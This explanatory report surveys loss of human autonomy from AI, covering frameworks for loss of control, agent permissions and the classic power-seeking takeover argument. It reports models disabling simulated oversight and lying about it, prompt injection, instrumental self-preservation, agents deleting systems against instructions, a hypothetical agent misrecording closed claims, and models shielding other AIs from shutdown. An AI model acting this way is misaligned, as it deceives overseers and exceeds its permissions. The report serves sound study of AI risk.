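# Loss of human autonomy from AI: the range of catastrophic outcomes and the arguments over them

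## Human autonomy, AI agents and three routes to harm

Loss of human autonomy from AI is a reduction in people's power to set their own goals and act on them, caused by how artificial intelligence systems behave or how people use them. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility of machines escaping human control. It has become more pressing now that companies sell systems that send email, spend money and run code, whereas earlier ones only produced text for a person to read. The outcomes commentators expect range from a failure corrected within days to the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity.

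### What autonomy is

Philosophers and psychologists have defined autonomy in many ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, offers a workable definition. It treats autonomy as self-rule, meaning that people can in practice choose goals that fit their own values and guide their actions by them. Autonomy has two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation. Without competence, people can neither judge their own reasons well nor carry out their choices.

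AI can damage one of these without damaging the others. If a chatbot flatters a man into a belief he would otherwise have dropped, he may still act on it freely, so his agency is intact, but the belief is no longer fully his. A woman who is denied benefits by an automated decision she cannot appeal knows what she wants but lacks the power to get it. A translator who has let software do her work for years may lose the ability to tell a good translation from a bad one, and she may not notice this loss of competence for some time.

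Bengio and colleagues add the condition in their glossary that an autonomous person has meaningful options. They also concede that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, which makes any loss of it hard to measure.

Groups can have autonomy too. Collective autonomy, in the same glossary, is a group's effective capacity to form shared beliefs, values and goals and to act on them, again without undue outside influence and with real options. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, take the idea all the way up to humanity. They write about control where others write about autonomy, but what they mean by it is close: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account anything able to set goals can have control, be it one person, a political party or the whole species, and it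 needs four things:

- It must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. (Their term, borrowed from cybernetics, is "requisite variety".)
- The parts of the system it relies on must pull in roughly the same direction.

A parliament that can't agree on anything fails at the first of these, however free its members are. Control in this sense is also relative, since one group may have it while another in the same situation has lost it, and a group can lose control over small matters but keep it over large ones. A claim that AI reduces human autonomy is therefore incomplete unless we know whose autonomy is reduced and over which matters.

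### From answers to actions

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that turns an input into an output. In a plain chatbot, the output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Developers make one by adding "scaffolding", software that connects a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer's controls. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model generates a plan and a first action, such as a web search. The scaffolding carries out the search and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next action. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

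Tool access means the connections and permissions that let the system act on the world. If a chatbot drafts a letter with the wrong sum in it, the mistake goes no further until somebody sends the letter. An agent connected to the user's mailbox can send it without that step. Bengio and colleagues argue that agent failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Where several agents work together, one agent's mistake can also pass to the next, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

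How much harm an agent could do depends heavily on where someone puts it to work. Researchers distinguish three features of a deployment:

- Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the agent deals with. An energy grid or a financial system ranks high, a grocery order low.
- Access is the set of resources and channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as an internet connection, cloud computing or a link to other software.
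- Permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code, opening accounts or starting a payment.

An AI agent can have access to information without having permission to act on it, though the two are easily confused. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT, show the difference. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent already has the access it needs to notice the lower price, and it checks the shop's price-match policy, but it needs the user's approval before starting a refund request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can similarly approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI also plans to give Dots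 their own email addresses, which would widen their access further.

Bengio and colleagues use the three features to discuss AI systems that escape human control, but the features matter just as much for ordinary mistakes and crime. For example, an agent can make a wrong payment only if it is able to make payments. Even the limits set by a careful designer don't stay fixed, because restrictions on access and permissions take time and money, and competition can push companies to relax them.

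### How many people use agents

Personal agents became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, which it described as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). OpenAI followed with Dots later that month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could have one. On 2 December OpenAI opened the service to subscribers on its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

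Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and in the first week Meta had to work with the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

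Setting up an agent is easier than using it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing Meta's internal data from the weeks after the launch, reported that the agent had more than 4 million weekly users, of whom more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt.

These are still small numbers relative to the whole population. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 30 September that, in a survey of 7,675 people, 8% of American adults used agentic AI and 18% thought agents were a good idea. Dots had been on sale for a day, so the share using agents has probably risen since. Far more people use chatbots. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, in the previous week. The two surveys measured use differently,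 so the ratio between them is only rough, but most people who use AI evidently still ask it questions and act on the answers themselves. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, partly because they distrusted it and partly because they wanted gifts to stay personal.

Agents that write and run code came earlier; OpenAI launched its coding tool Codex in May 2025. A December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, found that most specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The survey counted products, not users, and is two years old. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave planning and booking travel as an example of what agents could not yet do, but by October Osmonbekov was listing booking travel among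 Muse's ordinary functions.

Meta is developing a standard with partners including Shopify and Walmart that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. It also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover, as Osmonbekov points out, so an agent can narrow the options its owner sees even when it faithfully follows instructions.

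### Error, malicious use and self-directed action

A harmful event involving an AI system can come about by error, by malicious use or by self-directed action.

An error is harm caused by a system failing at its task, when nobody wanted the harm and the system was not pursuing a goal of its own. In one documented case, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool.

Malicious use is harm that results when an AI system does what a person with harmful aims wants. For example, a swindler might use a properly working system to write messages in the voice of a victim's daughter.

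Self-directed action is action that pursues a goal and that either nobody asked for or breaks the system's instructions. "Goal" here describes a pattern in what a system does and doesn't imply consciousness or desire. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a given goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about what they had done when the researchers confronted them. Because the instruction strongly encouraged such behavior and the oversight was simulated, the study illustrates self-directed action better than it predicts how often it would happen in ordinary use.

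The usual explanation for self-directed action is misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. These parties may want different things, so a system that serves its user faithfully can still be misaligned with its developers or society. Misalignment can arise when developers train a system towards an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Misalignment can also arise when a system draws the wrong general lesson from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

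The coin case looks like an error because the agent failed at its task, but it also looks like a self-directed action because the agent competently made its way to a place where nobody had told it to go. The distinction hardly matters in a game, but it might matter a good deal for an agent that manages money, because making a system with the wrong goal more reliable would only make it more effective at pursuing it.

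Real incidents can combine the routes in other ways. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them while working follows them against its user's wishes. This involves both malicious use by the attacker and an error by the agent, which treats a stranger's text as an order. Someone might also instruct a system to disable the controls on it, and malicious use could then lead to actions that nobody can stop.

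Attempts to classify AI risks run into this difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them by cause, including by whether a human or an AI system was responsible. For 21% of the risks coded, responsibility lay with neither alone or was unclear. That figure combines interactions between people and machines with vague descriptions, so it does not measure how often the routes overlap. It does suggest that sorting risks by whether a human or an AI is responsible will leave a sizeable share unassigned.

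### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, the systems undermine human control, for example by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. This would require three conditions at once. The systems must be capable of undermining control; they must have a propensity to do so, through misalignment or because a person directs them to; and people must have deployed them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

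Passive loss of control can occur without such behaviour or any single harmful event, when people stop exercising real oversight because they rely on AI systems for decisions. For example, officials in a planning office might at first check each of an AI system's recommendations before signing it off. Later they check only a few, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. After some years they still have the legal power to overrule the system, but none of them has the time or the knowledge to say when they should.

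Chin and colleagues still consider both forms too narrow, because most definitions of this sort concern control over the AI. People care about whether they can get food, keep their friendships and rely on the services they use, and they can lose these things without any AI system gaining control of anything. If a faulty system halts a country's card payments for a day, shoppers go home without groceries even if its operators can switch it off at once. People might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system.

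The point is a good one, but under the wider definition, as these authors accept, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. A term that covers both a day without card payments and the end of human self-government is too broad to be much use in an argument about either. It is clearer to keep "loss of control" for the active and passive forms and to call the shoppers' trouble a brief loss of autonomy through error.

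## The range of outcomes, and how they differ from an AI escaping control

Loss of autonomy covers outcomes as different as shoppers being unable to pay by card for a day and humanity no longer governing itself. The table separates six outcomes discussed in arguments about AI. An AI system "intends" an outcome here if it pursues it as a goal.

| Outcome | Who loses autonomy | Who or what gains power | Must an AI intend it? | Can people undo it? |
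|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure soon put right | Users of one service, for hours or days | Usually nobody | No | Yes, though some victims may never get back what they lost |
| Lasting dependence and loss of skill | People and organisations that no longer do the work themselves | Suppliers of the AI systems | No | Usually, at a cost that rises as skilled people retire |
| Domination by a small group | Everyone outside the group | The group | No, obedient systems are enough | Perhaps, while outsiders still have means to resist |
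| A comfortable population without power | Most or all people, in public decisions more than in private life | AI systems, or the institutions that run on them | No | Yes, while people can still take decisions back |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity, including later generations | AI systems, or processes that nobody directs | No | No, by definition |
| Extinction | Everyone | AI systems if any go on working, otherwise nothing | No | No |

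An AI system might aim at any of these outcomes, and would probably be harder to stop if it did, but people can also reach each of them without such a system. The outcomes do not have to occur in order. For example, an engineered pandemic could cause extinction with no period of dependence before it.

Losing a result through a brief failure is different from losing an ability through dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, relies on this distinction. It measures "situational disempowerment", or whether someone in a particular case ends up with an inaccurate picture of the facts, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values. Someone who lets an assistant write her comment on a public proposal, and submits a view she doesn't hold, has failed to express her own view even though she could still have written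 the comment herself. The study counts a loss of skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the facts, form their values or act on them, so forgetting how to light a fire by rubbing sticks together wouldn't count for people who have matches.

Organisations can sometimes reverse their dependence. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it shrank its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the company started hiring again. Klarna could do this because other people still knew how to do the job. If every firm in an industry had made the same cut twenty years earlier, they would have nobody with those skills to hire.

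A comfortable population that has lost its influence is the hardest outcome to picture as a loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this might happen in culture. Machines could come to produce most of what people read and watch, and culture might then change faster than people can follow, leaving them to consume it without helping to make it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise allows that humanity could permanently lose its influence and still be materially prosperous. It distinguishes this from two other extreme outcomes, extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse. In such a collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the means to rebuild a viable future, which need not restore today's institutions.

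### Severity and persistence

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks outcomes on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any harmful process it has already started. The paper compares this to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is therefore different from irreversibility. If an agent erases the only copy of an archive, nobody can undo the harm, but its persistence is low because it is over in a second.

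The two scales yield three degrees of what these researchers call loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its users had told it to change nothing would fall here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

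The term is broader here than in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition would leave out the wiped database because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of those ended in extinction, two in pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

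The estimated cost, in dollars, then gives each scenario its position on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 exercise in which the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and they adjusted the figure for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, or 71 points, so none is a deviation. The literature they reviewed rarely describes small failures in enough detail to estimate their cost.

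The scheme separates nuisances from national emergencies well, but it has two weaknesses. First, Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, because the scenarios contain too little information about how long the harm would last. All 12 scenarios therefore lie along a single line, and none can be rated severe but easy to stop. Second, a dollar figure doesn't measure the loss of political influence, so a prosperous population with no say in its future might score close to zero. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented among their scenarios because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

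### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what sort of power people lose. Bales starts from two ordinary meanings of "power". One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things if a broad range of actions is open to them. Bales derives three forms of disempowerment from these meanings.

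Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Legitimacy matters because power over others can be harmless. A basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, but the players consent and the coach works for their benefit. Some philosophers hold that domination exists even if the stronger party never uses its power. Bales thinks AI systems that ran armies and economies and had seized political power would very likely dominate people in that sense. It is less clear whether the systems would use that power against people, and he concentrates on that question.

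Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Disenfranchisement occurs when humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

One of these forms can occur without the others. Under a dictator who rules through obedient AI systems, nearly everyone suffers domination, and many may be incapacitated too, but humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense because a human being still makes the decisions. The reverse is true of a comfortable population without power, whose members can live well day to day but have no influence over where society is going. The term "permanent disempowerment" is also ambiguous, because a dictatorship that could never end would permanently disempower almost every human being while leaving a human in charge.

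Extinction would leave no humans to shape the future, so it entails disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement could also make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to continue now make many decisions, which is one protection against extinction, and a civilisation run by systems indifferent to human welfare would lack it.

Bales developed the three forms for cases in which AI systems seize power. He mentions two other routes, a human group seizing power with AI and a world too complex for people to steer, but sets them aside. Applying his terms to those routes, as this report does, goes beyond his argument. He concludes that the most radical disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. That conclusion doesn't apply to the other two routes, because neither requires AI systems to gain that much power.

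### Hazard, event and consequence

A label such as "domination" describes an outcome, but preventing that outcome also requires knowing what would lead to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Chin later led the work on *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the event's effect on what people are trying to achieve.

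For a biological attack, the hazard is a model that is capable in biology, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The capability is a hazard but not yet a harm, because medical researchers may use the same model. Separating the steps shows where people could intervene. A developer can restrict the model before anyone misuses it, but after a release, a health service can only limit the consequences.

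Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether somebody means to cause harm.
- Competency: whether the system succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI systems or both together.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting.
- Linearity: whether causes follow one another in a simple chain or feed back on each other.
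- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a later one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

Malicious use differs from error in both intent and competency, because a human intends the harm and the system succeeds rather than fails. Self-directed action is harder to classify, since the system may be highly competent even though no human intends the harm.

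The model suits attacks and accidents best. A gradual loss of control can also fit, since Chin lists it alongside sudden loss and the definition of an event includes a change in circumstances. But nobody can say exactly when officials stopped really checking a machine's recommendations, which makes it hard to know when to step in.

### The classic scenario

In the best-known story about AI and human control, a single misaligned system becomes too capable for anyone to stop, takes power and shapes the future to suit its own goals, probably destroying humanity on the way. *Paths to failure* (2023), by Karl von Wendt and other participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, classifies scenarios by how far one AI system dominates its competitors and how far AI systems act without human operators. The best-known story has one dominant system acting on its own. In another scenario, humans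 operate the dominant system, and a company or state uses it to rule everyone else. In a third, many autonomous systems take over more and more functions until society breaks down. The present situation, with many systems and little autonomy, is the fourth combination.

Von Wendt and his collaborators thought that only the classic corner was stable. A ruling group would rely on its AI more and more until its members were figureheads, a process they called "takeover from within". Rival AI systems would not stay in balance, because whichever improved fastest would overtake the others. This argument depends on an AI system's intelligence having no practical ceiling, so that it could acquire any skill a rival had. Von Wendt's group also assumed from the start that sufficiently advanced AI would probably be uncontrollable and misaligned. Someone who rejects these assumptions therefore has no reason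 to expect the other three corners to turn into the classic one. Even on this map, a docile AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, for example through a hacking attack that ended up destroying most connected infrastructure.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define the classic scenario more narrowly in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They call it "loss of control from power-seeking AI", in which a system acquires resources, preserves itself and resists interference because these things help with almost any goal. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and called the scenario "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but that evidence has serious limitations. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. They did not assess passive loss of control.

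The classic scenario rests on three claims: an AI system seeks power, it succeeds, and people lose their autonomy because it succeeded. Most of the outcomes in the table can occur even if all three are false. Sienicki and Sienicki regard whether AI will "hate humanity" as the wrong question, since badly specified goals, harmful users and careless organisations can all do great damage even if the AI is not hostile.

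The difference affects which remedies would work. A reliable off switch would be a strong defence against a system that seeks power, if people noticed in time. It would do little against a dictator, who would not want to use it, or for a hospital that depends on the system and would have to turn patients away if it were shut down.

### How people lose control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues define control through people's own goals, so power over one thing doesn't guarantee it. A farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. A result that comes without any action doesn't count as control either, which is why nobody controls the sunrise, however reliable it is. Each of their four requirements for control (goals that people can set and change, a working loop, enough capacity and aligned parts) can fail without a machine taking over.

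People may be unable to set a goal or to drop one that no longer makes sense. An organisation that has paid heavily for an AI system built around one goal may keep that goal because replacing the system would cost too much.

The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening can fail at any stage. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will overlook many of its elderly passengers. It may decide sensibly from that data and still cut the routes they need.

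Capacity depends on what a system will do as well as on what it could do. In 2014 the Swiss air force had its own aircraft but flew them only during business hours. When an incident happened outside those hours, the air force had to call on the French and the Italians.

Alignment fails when the parts of an organisation work against its purpose or against each other. For example, if a delivery firm pays drivers a bonus for each barcode they scan at the right address, drivers may scan the code and keep the parcel.

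Capacity also trades off against alignment. If the delivery firm dictates every turn its drivers take, they will do as it wishes but won't know what to do when a road is closed. Similarly, wider permissions let an AI agent cope with more situations but also give it more ways to act against the wishes of the people who deployed it.

People can lose control without an AI gaining it. AI has made evidence easy to fabricate, but checking evidence is still hard. A court facing a flood of forgeries may no longer be able to decide cases properly, even though the software that made them has gained no authority over the cases. In December 2025 a coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of a tool at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. This caused an outage of more than 13 hours, in which customers lost the use of a service without the agent gaining anything.

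### A benefits office

Suppose a city's welfare office lets an AI agent decide benefit claims. The council has set it the goal of paying every eligible household within two weeks and paying nobody else. The agent reads each application, looks up the household's earnings in a tax database, and then starts the payment or sends a refusal. Five caseworkers handle appeals and any claims the agent marks as doubtful.

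A failure of sensing could break the loop. If the tax database switched from reporting weekly earnings to monthly ones, the agent might keep multiplying by four, conclude that thousands of poor families were well off, and refuse them. The office might otherwise correct the error within days, but it counts every refusal as a fraud prevented, so its figures would look excellent.

Malicious use could overwhelm the office. A gang might use a language model to write 40,000 false applications with convincing payslips. The agent would correctly mark them as doubtful, which would send them to the five caseworkers. If together they can check 200 a day, the backlog would take 200 working days to clear, and honest claimants with complicated circumstances would have to wait. The gang may get some money, but neither it nor its AI would control the office.

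An AI agent that acts on its own initiative could pursue a different goal from the office that uses it. For example, managers at a benefits office might tell an agent to reduce the backlog of claims but forbid it to close any claim until the applicant has replied. The agent might close several hundred unanswered claims anyway and record them as withdrawn. This would shrink the backlog, as the managers asked, but it would not serve the office's goal of getting families paid.

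The office can lose the remaining requirement, the ability to change its goals, without any error, crime or disobedient agent. Suppose the council votes to extend the benefit to people who look after sick relatives, but only the supplier can alter the agent, the contract has years to run, and the caseworkers who knew how to assess such claims have left. The council still has the legal authority to make the change but no practical way to do so, which is passive loss of control. A claimant will meet an official much like the loan officer in *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), who can only say that nothing can be done. That paper compares the officer to someone performing a ritual, whose words make the computer's decision legally valid. It adds that the law has had centuries to learn how to restrain and punish companies but has no settled way to do so with AI systems.

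Something similar happened in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019, with software that did no more than flag applicants for childcare benefits as high-risk. Thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. Chin and colleagues treat the case as misalignment, presuming that the software picked people out by features related to nationality and income patterns. The case could equally be a failure of sensing, and they accept that a single failure often fits more than one of their headings. The four requirements are therefore more useful for finding what needs repair than for counting kinds of failure.

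A family that loses its benefits may lose its home, but the fault would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. If 20,000 households each miss $1,000 a month, the city withholds $20 million a month. If that amount is a crude measure of the economic loss, the loss would take almost six years to reach the $1.4 billion threshold. If a hundred cities of the same size use the same faulty agent, they withhold $2 billion a month and reach the threshold in about three weeks. Shared faults of this kind are a realistic worry. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software.

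Even a hundred failing cities fall far short of a catastrophe in Chin's sense, something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Sienicki and Sienicki list what else would have to happen: the harm must spread widely, efforts to stop it must fail, the damage must reach the scale of a civilisation, and people must then be unable to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence, and proof of the first is little evidence of the last.

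In the benefits case, the harm would spread further if banks, landlords and hospitals treated the agent's refusals as facts about a person. Efforts to stop the harm would fail if no office could still decide claims by hand. Governments could make matters worse by overreacting. Chin and colleagues imagine a state that sends troops to its border to replace an unreliable AI monitoring system, which the neighbouring country mistakes for an attack. But a government with a working payment system could send every household a flat sum until engineers repaired the agent. A catastrophe would probably require food supply, electricity and payments to fail together, leaving no working system to stand in for a broken one.

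Permanent disempowerment could happen more quietly, as authority passes to AI systems and people lose real influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. A benefits office might then run well by every ordinary measure, with every payment arriving on time, while the council kept meeting to approve rules that an AI agent had written.

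## The view that AI systems will take control against human wishes

Defenders of the classic takeover scenario argue from four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Most goals give a capable agent reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
3. Companies and governments will give such agents wide access, because access makes them useful.
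4. A sufficiently capable agent could defeat people's attempts to correct it.

### From Turing to Bengio

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even cleverer one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He said people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

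I. J. Good left open why an ultraintelligent machine might not be docile. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an answer in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They argued that agents with very different final goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom worried especially about a single system getting so far ahead of all others that nobody could restrain it.

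*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, revises the argument so that it doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant system. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans succeed. The argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some systems seek power in unintended ways on a scale that causes, say, more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) in aggregate, this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly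 all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The starkest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The central claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it. MIRI was pessimistic well before the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that one of its founders announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fool's Day 2022, ostensibly as a joke. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in February 2025, makes the same case as the book at essay length. People who share the argument can still differ widely over how far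 to trust it. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully, whereas Carlsmith's 2022 figure for his whole chain was "more than 10%".

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, holds a more moderate version of this view. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he listed loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but did not think they were inevitable.

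### How goals go wrong

Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives, not for errors. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and errors to an employee giving a bad presentation.

Training an AI system towards an imperfect measure is usually called goal misspecification. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, researchers wanted a system to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. When people rated another system on how well it grasped an object, it learned only to appear to grasp it. Finding solutions nobody thought of makes a system valuable, but the better it gets at this, the harder it is to predict where it will satisfy the measure without achieving the real aim.

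Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the measure is perfect. Several different goals may produce the same good behaviour during training, and training does not control which of them the system ends up with. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman ran a simulated evolution in which agents could hide from predators in trees. The agents that emerged were so strongly drawn to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death sooner than leave them. The selection process had favoured survival and reproduction, and what it produced was a fondness for trees. (Carlsmith takes the experiment from a book by Brian Christian and notes that he did not check the original.)

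Soares makes the same point with food. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people evolved a taste for sugar and fat when that taste led them to eat well, and that they later invented Oreos. His summary is "You don't get what you train for." On this view, an AI system's helpfulness today is weak evidence of how it will behave after it gains new powers, just as someone studying early humans' diets would not have predicted modern snack food.

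These experiments involve simple systems, and Carlsmith grants that failures like the boat's are generally easy to fix. The experiments show that goals can go wrong in these ways, but give little evidence of how often this would happen if competent developers were looking for the fault. MIRI thinks looking would not be enough, because developers can observe what a system does but have no reliable way to give it a particular goal or to check afterwards that it has that goal. It also would not help much if the system understood what they wanted. Carlsmith imagines agents that researchers have trained to collect bananas in a world full of people. The agents might come to understand human wishes very well, and act on them when people reward them with bananas, but still care only about bananas.

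Bengio traces the problem to both main stages in the training of current models. In the first, a model learns to imitate human writing, and he thinks it picks up a human drive for self-preservation. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the responses they like, which can teach a model to pursue the reward in ways they didn't ask for. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that models have also acted against instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds it hard to see how this would earn them reward, and suspects they are imitating the way people protect others like themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with colleagues, had already treated imitation and the maximisation of reward as separate sources of danger.

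### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

An AI system with a wrong goal does not necessarily endanger humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. The other town suffers, but engineers can still take the system off the grid. The danger grows if the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations or resists the engineers.

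Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with many different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as people want money for what it buys. Bostrom's list, which builds on Omohundro's, contains self-preservation, protecting one's existing goals from change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that only wants to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

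OpenAI produced a rudimentary example when it trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to seize the ramp first and lock it away. Each team learned to control the objects because doing so improved its score. Carlsmith thinks the researchers probably designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment shows how an incentive to take control can arise, but not whether training could remove it, because nobody tried to discourage the behaviour.

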